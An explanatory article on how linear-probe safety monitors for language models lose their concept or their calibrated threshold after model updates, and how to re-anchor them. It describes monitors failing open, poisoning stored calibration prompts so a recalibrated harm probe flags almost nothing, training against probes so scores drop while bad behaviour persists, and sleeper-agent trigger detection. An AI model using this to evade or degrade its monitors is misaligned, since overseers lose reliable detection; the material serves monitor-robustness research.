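# Tracking a concept's representation across neural network checkpoints and re-anchoring readouts

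## The problem of finding a concept again after further training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network does better on some measure. Developers save copies of the complete set of weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. A released model and the update that replaces it are also two checkpoints if the update started from the original's weights.

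The network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below and passes a new list upward. The list that a layer produces for a given input, at a given position in the text, is called an activation. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examined language models whose activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. A single entry seldom means anything to a human reader, but the whole vector often carries recognisable information. For example, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) plotted the activations of LLaMA-2 language models along the two directions in which they varied most, and simple true statements separated visibly from false ones.

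A concept here is a property that each input has or lacks, such as truth. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that assigns 1 or 0 to every sample in a dataset. In practice, a researcher specifies a concept with labelled examples and a rule for new cases. The rule is needed because any finite set of examples fits many concepts that differ on other inputs.

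A readout is any function that maps activations to a prediction about a concept. The most common kind is the probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study what happens between a network's input and output. A probe is specific to the checkpoint whose activations it was trained on. Further training changes the activations, and the probe may then fail or keep producing plausible predictions that track something else. Re-anchoring means adjusting or refitting the readout so that it measures the intended concept again.

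### Probes, scores and thresholds

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation *x* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

The vector *w* defines a direction in activation space, and the probe's score depends only on an activation's position along that direction. The two most common probes compute *w* differently.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

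*p*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)),

and searches for the *w* and *b* that minimise the cross-entropy, the sum over labelled examples of −log *p*(*x*) for positives and −log(1 − *p*(*x*)) for negatives. Confident mistakes cost most. The difference-in-means probe needs no search. It takes the average activation μ₊ of the positive examples and the average μ₋ of the negative ones, and sets

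*w* = μ₊ − μ₋.

The difference in means and the direction found by logistic regression can be quite different, for a reason that Marks and Tegmark explain. Suppose that truth moves an activation by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature moves it by a widely varying amount along (1, 1). The difference in means is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction. The best classifier uses (1, −1) instead, because the unrelated feature cancels out of that score. Logistic regression moves toward the best classifier, so its direction tilts away from the concept's own.

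The tilt can affect how well a probe's direction changes a model's answers. Marks and Tegmark fitted difference-in-means and logistic probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction moved the answers 77% of the way to those the model gave for true statements, compared with 13% for the logistic direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 55%, so the size of the gap depends on the model.

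The user of a probe picks a threshold and flags every input that scores at or above it. The true-positive and false-positive rates at that threshold are the probe's operating point. AUROC, the usual summary of a probe's quality, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

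Suppose a probe scores three harmful requests 2, 3 and 4 and three harmless ones −1, 0 and 1, and flags any score above a threshold of 1.5. It classifies every request correctly, and its AUROC is 1. If a model update adds 1 to every score, AUROC is still 1, but the probe now flags one of the three harmless requests. This is Shire and Kim's main argument, in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), against judging an old probe by AUROC alone.

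Equal AUROC also does not show that two probes measure the same thing. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, fitted logistic and difference-in-means probes for rhetorical questions on Reddit comments. The two probes had similar AUROC, but of the questions that either probe ranked in its top fifth, only about a quarter were in the top fifth for both.

### Why anyone needs the concept found again

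The clearest reason to find a concept again after further training is that some monitors are already in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that its findings informed probes now deployed against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, Google's language model. When developers update the model under such a probe, the probe's vector *w* still refers to the coordinates of the model they replaced.

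A probe can also serve as a training objective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning language models to reduce the scores of probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. If a probe is fitted beforehand and then frozen, its score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists, because the representation has drifted away from what the probe reads.

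*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described the general form of this failure before linear classifier probes existed. It considers an agent that predicts the world with a model, called its ontology, and has a goal that assigns a value to each state in that model. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer apply to anything. For example, an agent taught classical physics must hold a region of space at a given temperature, where temperature means the movement of atoms, but its new quantum model may contain no atoms. De Blanc proposed a way to map the new states back to the old ones for small finite models.

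An entry on the website LessWrong, *ontology identification*, describes a similar case in more detail. A machine is built to make as much diamond as possible. Its world model represents carbon atoms as objects of type 6, each with a list of the atoms it bonds to, and its goal counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6. Then it learns nuclear physics, and its best models of the world no longer contain basic objects of type 6. The common-sense fix is to count nuclei with six protons instead, but the entry gives no general formula for redirecting the count and treats this as an open problem. According to the entry, a more efficient way of representing diamonds would cause the same problem, and would probably come much sooner than new physics. Further training of a neural network can produce that sort of change.

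John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* describes the difficulty as it arises between two minds. People care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, and not about the light that reaches their eyes. These things are latent variables in a person's model of the world. The problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to them, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes no corresponding variable exists, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts.

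*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a partial solution for two models that make the same predictions about some observations, where each model's latent variable accounts for all the dependence between those observations. The first model's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second's exactly when each observation alone is enough to determine the first model's latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies, because any large chunk of the gas reveals it and the chunks are otherwise independent. But the theorem establishes only that the function exists, not that it is linear or how to find it among thousands of activations. Further training also usually aims to change predictions, so the models before and after training may not agree as the theorem requires.

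Probes also differ from agents in a way that makes the probe's problem worse. De Blanc's goal is undefined on the new states, so the agent cannot plan until someone repairs the goal. A linear probe still returns a number for any vector of the right length, whatever the coordinates now represent.

### Drift, erasure and change of meaning

Further training can do three things to a concept, all of which can be shown in a network with two-dimensional activations. The concept in this example is "this request is harmful". In the original checkpoint, the first coordinate is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The second coordinate, *u*, varies between −1 and 1 for reasons unrelated to harm. A difference-in-means probe gives *w* = (2, 0), which ranks every harmful request above every harmless one.

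In coordinate drift, the concept is still encoded, but in a different direction, position or scale. For example, if the first coordinate originally encodes harm, rotating the activations by 90 degrees moves harm to the second coordinate. In erasure, the concept can no longer be read from the activations. In the same example, the first coordinate would become zero for every request. In a change of meaning, the axis stays where it was but responds to different inputs, such as alarming words, whether or not the request is harmful.

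The table gives the results on a stored test set in which all the harmful requests use alarming words and all the harmless ones use bland words, as easily happens.

| Checkpoint | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | AUROC of old probe | AUROC of refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, *u*) | (−1, *u*) | 1 | 1 |
| After coordinate drift | (−*u*, 1) | (−*u*, −1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| After erasure | (0, *u*) | (0, *u*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
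| After change of meaning | (1, *u*) | (−1, *u*) | 1 | 1 |

The old probe falls to chance under both drift and erasure, so distinguishing them requires refitting on labelled examples. Neither the old probe nor the refitted one detects a change of meaning. Detecting that requires testing a request such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which comes from XSTest, a set of prompts that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests. This request lies at −1 in the original checkpoint and at +1 after the change. The confusion is realistic, since Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful, even on the models they were trained on, before any update.

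Further training can also change how the network uses a concept without changing which cases the concept covers. Suppose the upper layers used the first coordinate to decide whether to refuse, but later training taught the network to refuse on other grounds. Harmful requests still lie at +1 and the probe still finds them, but its score is no longer evidence about what the network will do.

Most studies of old probes test only for the first two outcomes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) retrained probes on updated models, recovered most of the performance that the frozen probes had lost, and concluded that the updates had caused drift rather than erased the signal. That inference is sound, but Duan scored the probes on a fixed set of labelled prompts, so the results don't show how the probes now respond to other kinds of input.

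A concept is erased for linear readouts when no linear predictor of it achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that this holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction if the positive and negative examples have the same mean activation. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class mean, so if the means coincide, always predicting its output at the shared mean does at least as well. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) concludes that a logistic probe refitted to optimality then outputs a constant and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it.

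Equal class means can still leave traces of the concept, though. If positives score 1, 1 and −2 along some direction while all negatives score 0, both means are 0 but AUROC is still two thirds. If harmful requests sat at +1 and −1 in equal numbers and harmless ones at 0, a readout that took the absolute value would separate them perfectly. Anyone claiming erasure therefore has to specify which class of readouts failed.

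In practice, a concept's direction usually turns by less than 90 degrees. If the two classes form round clouds of equal spread and the line between their means turns by an angle θ, an unchanged probe along the old line keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, which is 87% at 30 degrees and zero at 90. For each checkpoint, Tang and colleagues measure how far the central direction of a concept's positive examples has turned, how widely the examples spread around it and how long their vectors are. These measurements track how the representations of a fixed set of examples change, but not which new inputs the model now represents in the same region.

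### Why successive checkpoints are the easier case

Two networks that start from different random weights do not share a coordinate system, even if they have the same design and training data. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, so the seventh unit of one network need not correspond to the seventh unit of another. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that independently trained networks often arrange inputs in similar ways relative to one another, but that the same input has different coordinates in each network. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) warns that the result of any comparison depends on this arbitrary choice of coordinates unless the choice is removed first. This problem affects any attempt to apply one network's probe to another without aligning the two.

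A later checkpoint inherits its layers and coordinates from the earlier one, and each weight has moved from a known starting point. How far the activations move depends on the training. Tsatsos compared activations on the same prompts before and after training, and found cosines of at least 0.9998 in the available checkpoints made by reinforcement learning alone. After distillation, which here meant fine-tuning on long reasoning texts written by a stronger model, the cosines were 0.79 to 0.96. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees across the distilled and instruction-tuned successors. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically lie within a degree or so of a right angle, so the old direction is still a very good first guess even after a turn of 35 degrees.

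The advantage depends on shared descent, and similarity of purpose does not replace it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, whom Tsatsos cites, worked with "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction that revealed the trigger carried over well between sleeper agents with different hidden goals but the same base model, but it did not carry over between base models. Shared descent also helps less when an update changes the model's design. One of the updates that Shire and Kim studied enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 32,768 tokens, the word pieces in which a language model receives text. A changed vocabulary can split the same sentence differently and so change which token is at the position the probe reads.

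Shared coordinates have one disadvantage, which is that they can make a probe's failure harder to notice. An old probe tends to keep producing plausible scores on a close descendant of its original network, even when the concept's representation has changed. On an unrelated network, it would usually score near chance on the first labelled test, and whoever runs it would know to start again.

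## Running the old readout unchanged on the new checkpoint

The easiest way to look for a concept in a new checkpoint is to apply the old probe unchanged. The tester needs stored, labeled inputs, preferably ones not used to fit the probe or choose its threshold. The tester runs each input through both checkpoints, takes the activation at the same layer and position in each, and scores it with the old *w* and *b*. The tester then compares the AUROC and the share of inputs above the old threshold before and after the update.

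Many probes also standardise each entry of the activation before scoring it, by subtracting the entry's mean over the training examples and dividing by its standard deviation. These means and standard deviations are part of the probe, so they have to come from the old checkpoint too. Tsatsos and Shire and Kim both keep them fixed. Recomputing them on the new checkpoint would re-anchor the probe, so the test would no longer show how the probe behaves in use.

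The difficulty of the test depends on which token positions the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Activations on the tokens of a text stayed essentially the same, but those at the position where the model forms its answer changed. A probe that reads the last token of a prompt is therefore affected more by post-training than one that averages over the prompt.

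The input format can also change. A base model, which has had no post-training, takes plain text, while an assistant model's input has markers around each turn of the conversation. If the format and the weights change together, the tester can't tell which one changed the scores. Three of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons have this problem.

Hardware differences and sampling both add noise, so both need checking before anyone attributes a change to the update. Shire and Kim ran the same weights on two types of graphics processor and got identical activations at only one of 17 layers, though the false-positive rate differed by at most 0.3% of its value. Sampling matters much more. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about ten of 1,000 harmless prompts score above the threshold, and chance alone moves that count by about three. Shire and Kim therefore averaged their results over 1,000 different splits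 of the prompts into those that set the threshold and those that test it.

### How often the ranking survives

Duan ran the test on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four kinds of probe, which Duan calls monitors. One kind detected harmful requests, another personal information, and a third high-stakes situations. The fourth, the "refusal-compliance" monitor, distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers.

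Duan applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to reduce the resources needed to run it. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices to add to them. Duan trained three additions, for general instruction following, safe refusals and the removal of personal information, and tested each both as a separate attachment and merged into the weights. For the last update, QLoRA, Duan trained a safety addition on top of a quantized model.

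The design has five probes per setting, each fitted on a different subsample of the training data, for a total of 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells. Duan completed 2,520 of them, because three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma. All of these probes had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update as an operational failure.

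| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, attached | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Almost exactly the same probes broke whether the LoRA was attached or merged, so the damage comes from the training rather than from how the model is served. Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because, unlike fine-tuning, it is designed to preserve the model's outputs, which also keeps activations mostly in place.

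The 2,520 cells provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 21 updated models, and probes that share a model, a layer and most of their training data tend to fail together. Duan's confidence intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if the cells were independent. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to remain clear despite this, and it holds in both models.

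Big drops occurred in 57% of cells for the personal-information monitor, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. Training on the monitored behaviour does not fully explain these differences. It could explain the drops for personal information, since two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to rewrite text containing such information, but the refusal-compliance monitor stayed comparatively stable even when the update trained refusals.

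Part of the spread comes from where the monitors started. If the scores of both classes follow normal curves with the same standard deviation, and *d* is the distance between the class means in standard deviations, then

AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Tsatsos gives the derivation: the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is itself normal, with mean *d* and standard deviation √2, and AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero. The curve flattens near 1. The refusal-compliance monitor started at a median AUROC of 0.993 and the personal-information monitor at 0.848. If an update removed a fifth of the separation *d* from each, the first would lose 0.018 of AUROC and the second 0.053, and only the second would count as a big drop. But the starting points don't explain everything.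 Converted in the same way, the median losses come to roughly 8% of the separation for refusal-compliance and 31% for personal information.

Duan also tested whether these failures were predictable before running the updated model. The predictors used facts available in advance, such as the kind of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of its training activations. Duan compared them with lookup tables that gave the average loss in similar cells, and scored both by the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

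| What the predictor had not seen | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The particular update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| The monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| The model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| The whole family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The learned predictors beat the tables by Duan's preset margin of 0.05 in every case except an unseen model. The study used two models, so that case meant learning from one and predicting the other, as someone with a new model would have to do. Duan recommends using prediction only to decide which probes to test first. Checking the riskiest 30% of cells caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives did. This saves less work if labelled prompts are already stored, because one pass of a prompt through the new model gives the activations at every layer.

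Old probes have worked much better on other fine-tuned models. Tsatsos applied probes for harmful requests to successor models trained with distillation or instruction tuning, both heavier interventions than Duan's small LoRA runs. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another source. How far the harm direction had rotated did not predict the change in AUROC. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, more than the cosine of the rotation angle would suggest.

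One possible reason for the disagreement is that the probes read different token positions. Duan read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, the position that *Represented but misread* found changed most. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text, at the layer that worked best on the training prompts. A comparison by Shire and Kim is consistent with this explanation. When the OLMo-2 base model received its first post-training, AUROC rose by 0.003 for a probe that averaged over the user's message and fell by 0.048 for a probe that read the last position. The last-position probe also used a newly selected layer and regularisation, so position may not be the whole cause. Layer choice alone is unlikely to explain Duan's losses, because they appeared at most of the six layers.

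### Why a good ranking can hide a bad threshold

AUROC ignores the threshold, so it can miss an update that moves many scores across it.

Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests are normally distributed with means 0 and 3, and both have standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless requests and about 75% of harmful ones. The formula above gives an AUROC of Φ(3/√2), or 0.98. The table shows what happens if an update changes the scores but the threshold stays at 2.33.

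| Effect of the update on scores | AUROC | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Adds 0.5 to every score | 0.98 | 3.4% | 88% |
| Subtracts 1 from every score | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Multiplies every score by 1.2 | 0.98 | 2.6% | 86% |
| Subtracts 1.5 from harmful requests only | 0.86 | 1.0% | 20% |

AUROC does not reflect the changes in the second to fourth rows. In the last row, AUROC falls well past Duan's limit for a big drop, but the false alarm rate stays the same, so monitoring that rate alone would miss the problem.

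Shire and Kim measured how common such threshold failures are in 16 public updates of language models with up to nine billion parameters. Two of the updates appear twice, with different prompt sets, which gives 18 comparisons. For each comparison, they fitted a probe for harmful prompts on the older checkpoint, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both to the newer checkpoint. They count a probe as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and as failing open if the rate falls to half or less.

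The false-positive rate rose most between the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 and its instruction-following version, from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless requests. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911, a change of 0.0058, and none of the 18 comparisons showed a larger change in either direction. All of these probes were still healthy by Duan's criteria.

Ten probes failed closed and one failed open. Detection rose in all ten that failed closed, as in the second row of the example, because scores rose for harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. The other probe failed open when Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2. Its detection rate fell from 74% to 37% while its AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973, very close to the third row. Failing open is worse for a safety monitor because its operator sees only a drop in alarms.

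It is less clear which kinds of update cause these failures. In the nine comparisons where the older checkpoint was a base model and both checkpoints read plain text, eight probes failed closed. In the other nine, two failed closed and one failed open. The two groups also differ in their prompts and input format, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference to the kind of update. *The Base Case*, a concurrent anonymous study they summarise, found that in OLMo-3 and Apertus models, updates to a model with earlier post-training moved a threshold less than updates to a base model. Shire and Kim's OLMo-2 series shows a similar pattern. The first post-training step multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9 and the next two by about 1.05 each, although the first step also changed the input format.

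A small amount of training can make an old probe unreliable. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 on several sets of conversations and found that 25 steps on a safety-oriented set, PKU-SafeRLHF, raised the probe's false-positive rate to 21 times its target at the worst layer. The same number of steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, raised it to 1.6 times the target. Longer training did not make the damage worse. In all of these runs, the average activation of harmless prompts moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction, but after safety training it moved a long way and slightly towards the harmful side. Shire and Kim suggest that this shift may explain the false positives, but they do not claim to have shown that it caused them. Each result comes from a single training run.

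The choice of threshold also affects how many probes fail. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, 6 of the 18 probes failed instead of 11. This is partly because the same shift in scores multiplies a low false-positive rate by more than a high one. In the example, adding 0.5 to every score multiplies a false-positive rate of 1% by 3.4 but a rate of 5% by only 2.5. The shift still adds more false alarms at 5%, so a looser threshold is not necessarily safer.

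These results conflict with Duan's less than they seem to. Duan tested whether old probes still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, and found that they often did this less well after fine-tuning. Shire and Kim tested whether the old threshold still gives the intended rates, and found that it often did not, even where the ranking had barely changed. Duan's finding that quantization does almost no damage therefore applies only to ranking. Duan also recorded detection at a false-positive rate of 1%, but that measure sets a new threshold to give 1% on the new scores, so it can't show whether the old threshold still gives that rate.

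The difference between the questions doesn't fully explain the difference in results, however. In Shire and Kim's own LoRA runs, the median change in AUROC was about −0.009, compared with −0.037 in Duan's. The models, prompts, tasks and amounts of training all differ, and Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the gap.

### Checking the threshold without new labels

Shire and Kim found that two numbers describe most of the movement, namely the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Their two-moment model takes each old score *s* and replaces it with

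μ₁ + (*s* − μ₀) · σ₁ / σ₀,

then counts how many of the new values reach the threshold. They registered predictions for 63 combinations of update and layer before they had any evaluation scores for them. The modelled change in the false-positive rate came within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 57. A simpler version that shifted the scores but kept their spread managed 46. Most of those rates had barely moved, though, which makes a close match easy. Among the 22 that moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was close in 17 and the shift alone in nine. The model explains a change and does not forecast it, because it uses scores from the updated checkpoint.

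The same idea gives a check that someone can run after every update with stored harmless prompts alone. The estimated-rate check treats the scores as normal and computes

*G* = [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₀) / σ₀)],

where *T* is the old threshold. The numerator estimates the new false-positive rate and the denominator the old one. The check raises an alarm if *G*, averaged over the five probes that Shire and Kim fit for each setting, is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, adding 0.5 to every score gives *G* = 3.4 and sets off the alarm. Lowering only the scores of harmful requests gives *G* = 1 and does not.

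Shire and Kim tried the check on 156 combinations of update and layer. The false-positive rate had doubled or halved in about two thirds of them.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's limits on AUROC | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 92% | 90% |
| Counting stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| General test for any change in the scores (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 97% | 54% |

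Simple counting did about as well as the normal-approximation formula here. Either way, the check should measure the quantity that the probe's user cares about. A general test for changed scores flags too many updates, since most updates change the scores somehow, and a similarity index can miss the damage altogether. One index was at least 0.993 across the layers for an update that more than tripled the false-positive rate.

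When the false-positive rate has moved, the simplest repair is to choose a new threshold from the new checkpoint's scores on the same harmless prompts. In the nine comparisons where both checkpoints were given plain text, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It may not restore the old detection rate. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, detection was 40% before the update and 35% at the new threshold. Measuring that loss requires labelled harmful prompts.

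### Old probes over long stretches of pre-training

Updates to a finished model are short compared with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text over hundreds of thousands of steps or more. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, fitted probes on early pre-training checkpoints and applied them to later ones. The probes predicted whether the model would answer a given question correctly at least half the time, so the correct labels changed between checkpoints.

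An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on the checkpoint it was fitted on, so it had little signal to transfer. A small neural network that read activations from all layers did better. Fitted on OLMo 3 7B after 200,000 steps, it scored 0.764 there and 0.751 on the final pre-training checkpoint. On Apertus 8B, a probe from step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 on the last checkpoint, where a newly fitted one reached 0.786. A probe trained as a LoRA addition to OLMo's weights fell further, from 0.674 to 0.568. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the probe's dependence on the exact weights it was trained with.

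They conclude that the relation between activations and correct answers is a lasting property of the architecture, but a more modest explanation also fits. Hard questions tend to stay hard, so a probe that reads difficulty will keep ranking questions well as the model changes. One of their experiments gives some support to this explanation. When they added random noise to the weights of one checkpoint, its success rate fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 52% to 46%. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.789 to 0.760. The probe still ranked the questions almost as well as before, but it greatly overestimated the model's success rate.

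An old probe can also keep the same accuracy across checkpoints while falling further behind what a new linear probe could achieve. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted new probes at successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, using a million labels for each. The new probes' error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pre-training, and to 0.111 in the released base model.

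Long reinforcement learning runs can also make a probe less accurate. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied prompts that assign a task to each of several names and then ask for the task of one of them. They fitted a probe for the correct task on the base model and froze it. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a version of OLMo 3 7B underwent reinforcement learning on code. In contrast, the activations of the reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined had barely changed. The type of training therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether an old probe will still work.

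### What a failure and a pass each show

Coordinate drift and erasure can both lower the old probe's AUROC, so a fall doesn't show which occurred. Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe lost 0.150 in accuracy, while probes refitted at each checkpoint lost 0.072. They warn that even the gap between these two figures doesn't show how much of the loss came from rotation and how much from missing information.

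If AUROC drops from 0.95 to 0.80, the concept is still encoded well enough for a linear probe to reach at least 0.80 on those examples, because the old probe does. An AUROC far below 0.5 is also evidence that the concept survives, since reversing the sign of the score would give a good ranking. Complete erasure is possible only if AUROC is near 0.5. If the ranking holds but the false-positive rate changes, the scores have shifted or stretched, and a new threshold may be enough to fix the probe.

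If the old readout passes on the new checkpoint, the concept has not been erased on the stored examples, and any drift on them is too small to matter. Passing does not show that the network still uses the concept in the same way. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of compressed models in which a probe for harmful inputs kept its AUROC, but this did not guarantee that the compressed model still refused harmful requests.

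A pass on stored examples does not rule out a change of meaning either. Shire and Kim's probe passed both checks on Phi-3.5-mini, with an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.978 on Phi-3-mini, and a false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts that rose by only a sixth. But on the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, it raised 2.2 times as many false alarms as before. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models, with little change in AUROC. In both cases, the direction may have come to respond more to alarming language, or these prompts' scores may have drifted across the threshold.

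## Refitting the readout with labelled anchor examples

When an old probe fails on a new checkpoint, the most direct repair is to train a new one on the new activations. This takes anchor examples, which are stored inputs with trusted labels for the concept. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the update, store the inputs and their labels. Old activations or scores are no substitute, because the new checkpoint has to process the inputs again.
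2. Run each input through the new checkpoint and record its activations.
3. Fit a probe on some of the examples, and use the same examples to choose its layer and the strength of regularisation.
4. Measure AUROC on the remaining examples, and set the threshold on negatives that the fit did not use.

The test examples should not be near copies of the ones used for fitting. Duan kept prompts that shared a template or belonged to the same matched pair on the same side of the split, since a probe could otherwise score well by detecting the template.

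Choosing the layer can matter as much as collecting more labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* fitted probes for false statements at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models. The best layer was always 64% to 80% of the way from input to output. Using that layer instead of the last one lowered the error (1 − AUROC) by 0.018 to 0.085.

### What each repair needs and restores

A full refit is not always necessary. The table compares it with two smaller repairs.

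| Repair | Stored examples it needs | What it can restore | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a new threshold | Negatives only | The false-positive rate | Leaves the ranking as it is |
| Continue fitting from the old weights | Positives and negatives | The ranking, and both error rates after a new threshold | May keep outdated parts of the old direction |
| Fit from scratch | Positives and negatives, often more of them | The same | Discards whatever was still right in the old probe |

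In Shire and Kim's tests, setting a new threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts restored the false-positive rate but not always the detection rate. After the Mistral update with the most false alarms, detection on a second set of prompts fell from 71% to 63%. In the other comparisons between base models and their successors, detection stayed close to the old rate or rose.

The stored negatives should come from the same population as the prompts that set the original threshold. *The Base Case* found that harmless inputs from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. Using more negatives also reduces the random error in the false-positive rate. With a target of 1%, that error is about a third of the target for 1,000 negatives and about a seventh for 5,000.

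The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. Shire and Kim filled ten of the 1,000 places in the stored set with harmful prompts that the old probe scored very highly. Those ten used up the whole 1% allowance, so the new threshold was above the score of every genuine harmless prompt. The probe then flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

If the ranking has deteriorated, changing the threshold won't repair it, and the probe needs new weights. Regularised logistic regression has a single best solution, so once the fit has converged, starting from the old weights gives the same probe as starting from scratch.

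The starting point matters if the fit stops early or uses little regularisation. Each step of plain gradient descent changes *w* by a weighted sum of the anchors' activations. With 50 anchors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the steps can change *w* only within a subspace of at most 50 dimensions, and the component of *w* outside that subspace keeps its old value. Keeping this component helps after a small update to the network, when the old direction is still a good guess. After a large update, it can distort scores on new inputs without affecting the fit to the anchors.

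*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refitted linear probes while fine-tuning language models, either from scratch for 5,000 optimisation steps or from their previous weights for 2,000. The two approaches gave similar results, but the comparison is indirect because the probes influenced the fine-tuning, so each approach produced a different model.

### How much information survives an update

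Refits on labelled examples suggest that fine-tuning usually moves a concept's representation without erasing it. Across 42 cells, Duan's retrained probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost. At that rate, a probe whose AUROC had fallen from 0.85 to 0.75 would return to about 0.848. The median does not show how little the probes recovered in the worst cases.

Refitting helped much less in Shire and Kim's study, because their frozen probes had mostly kept their ranking of examples. It changed AUROC by a median of 0.002 across 16 comparisons, each covering many layers. Shire and Kim also summarise another anonymous study, which followed OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B through post-training. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses.

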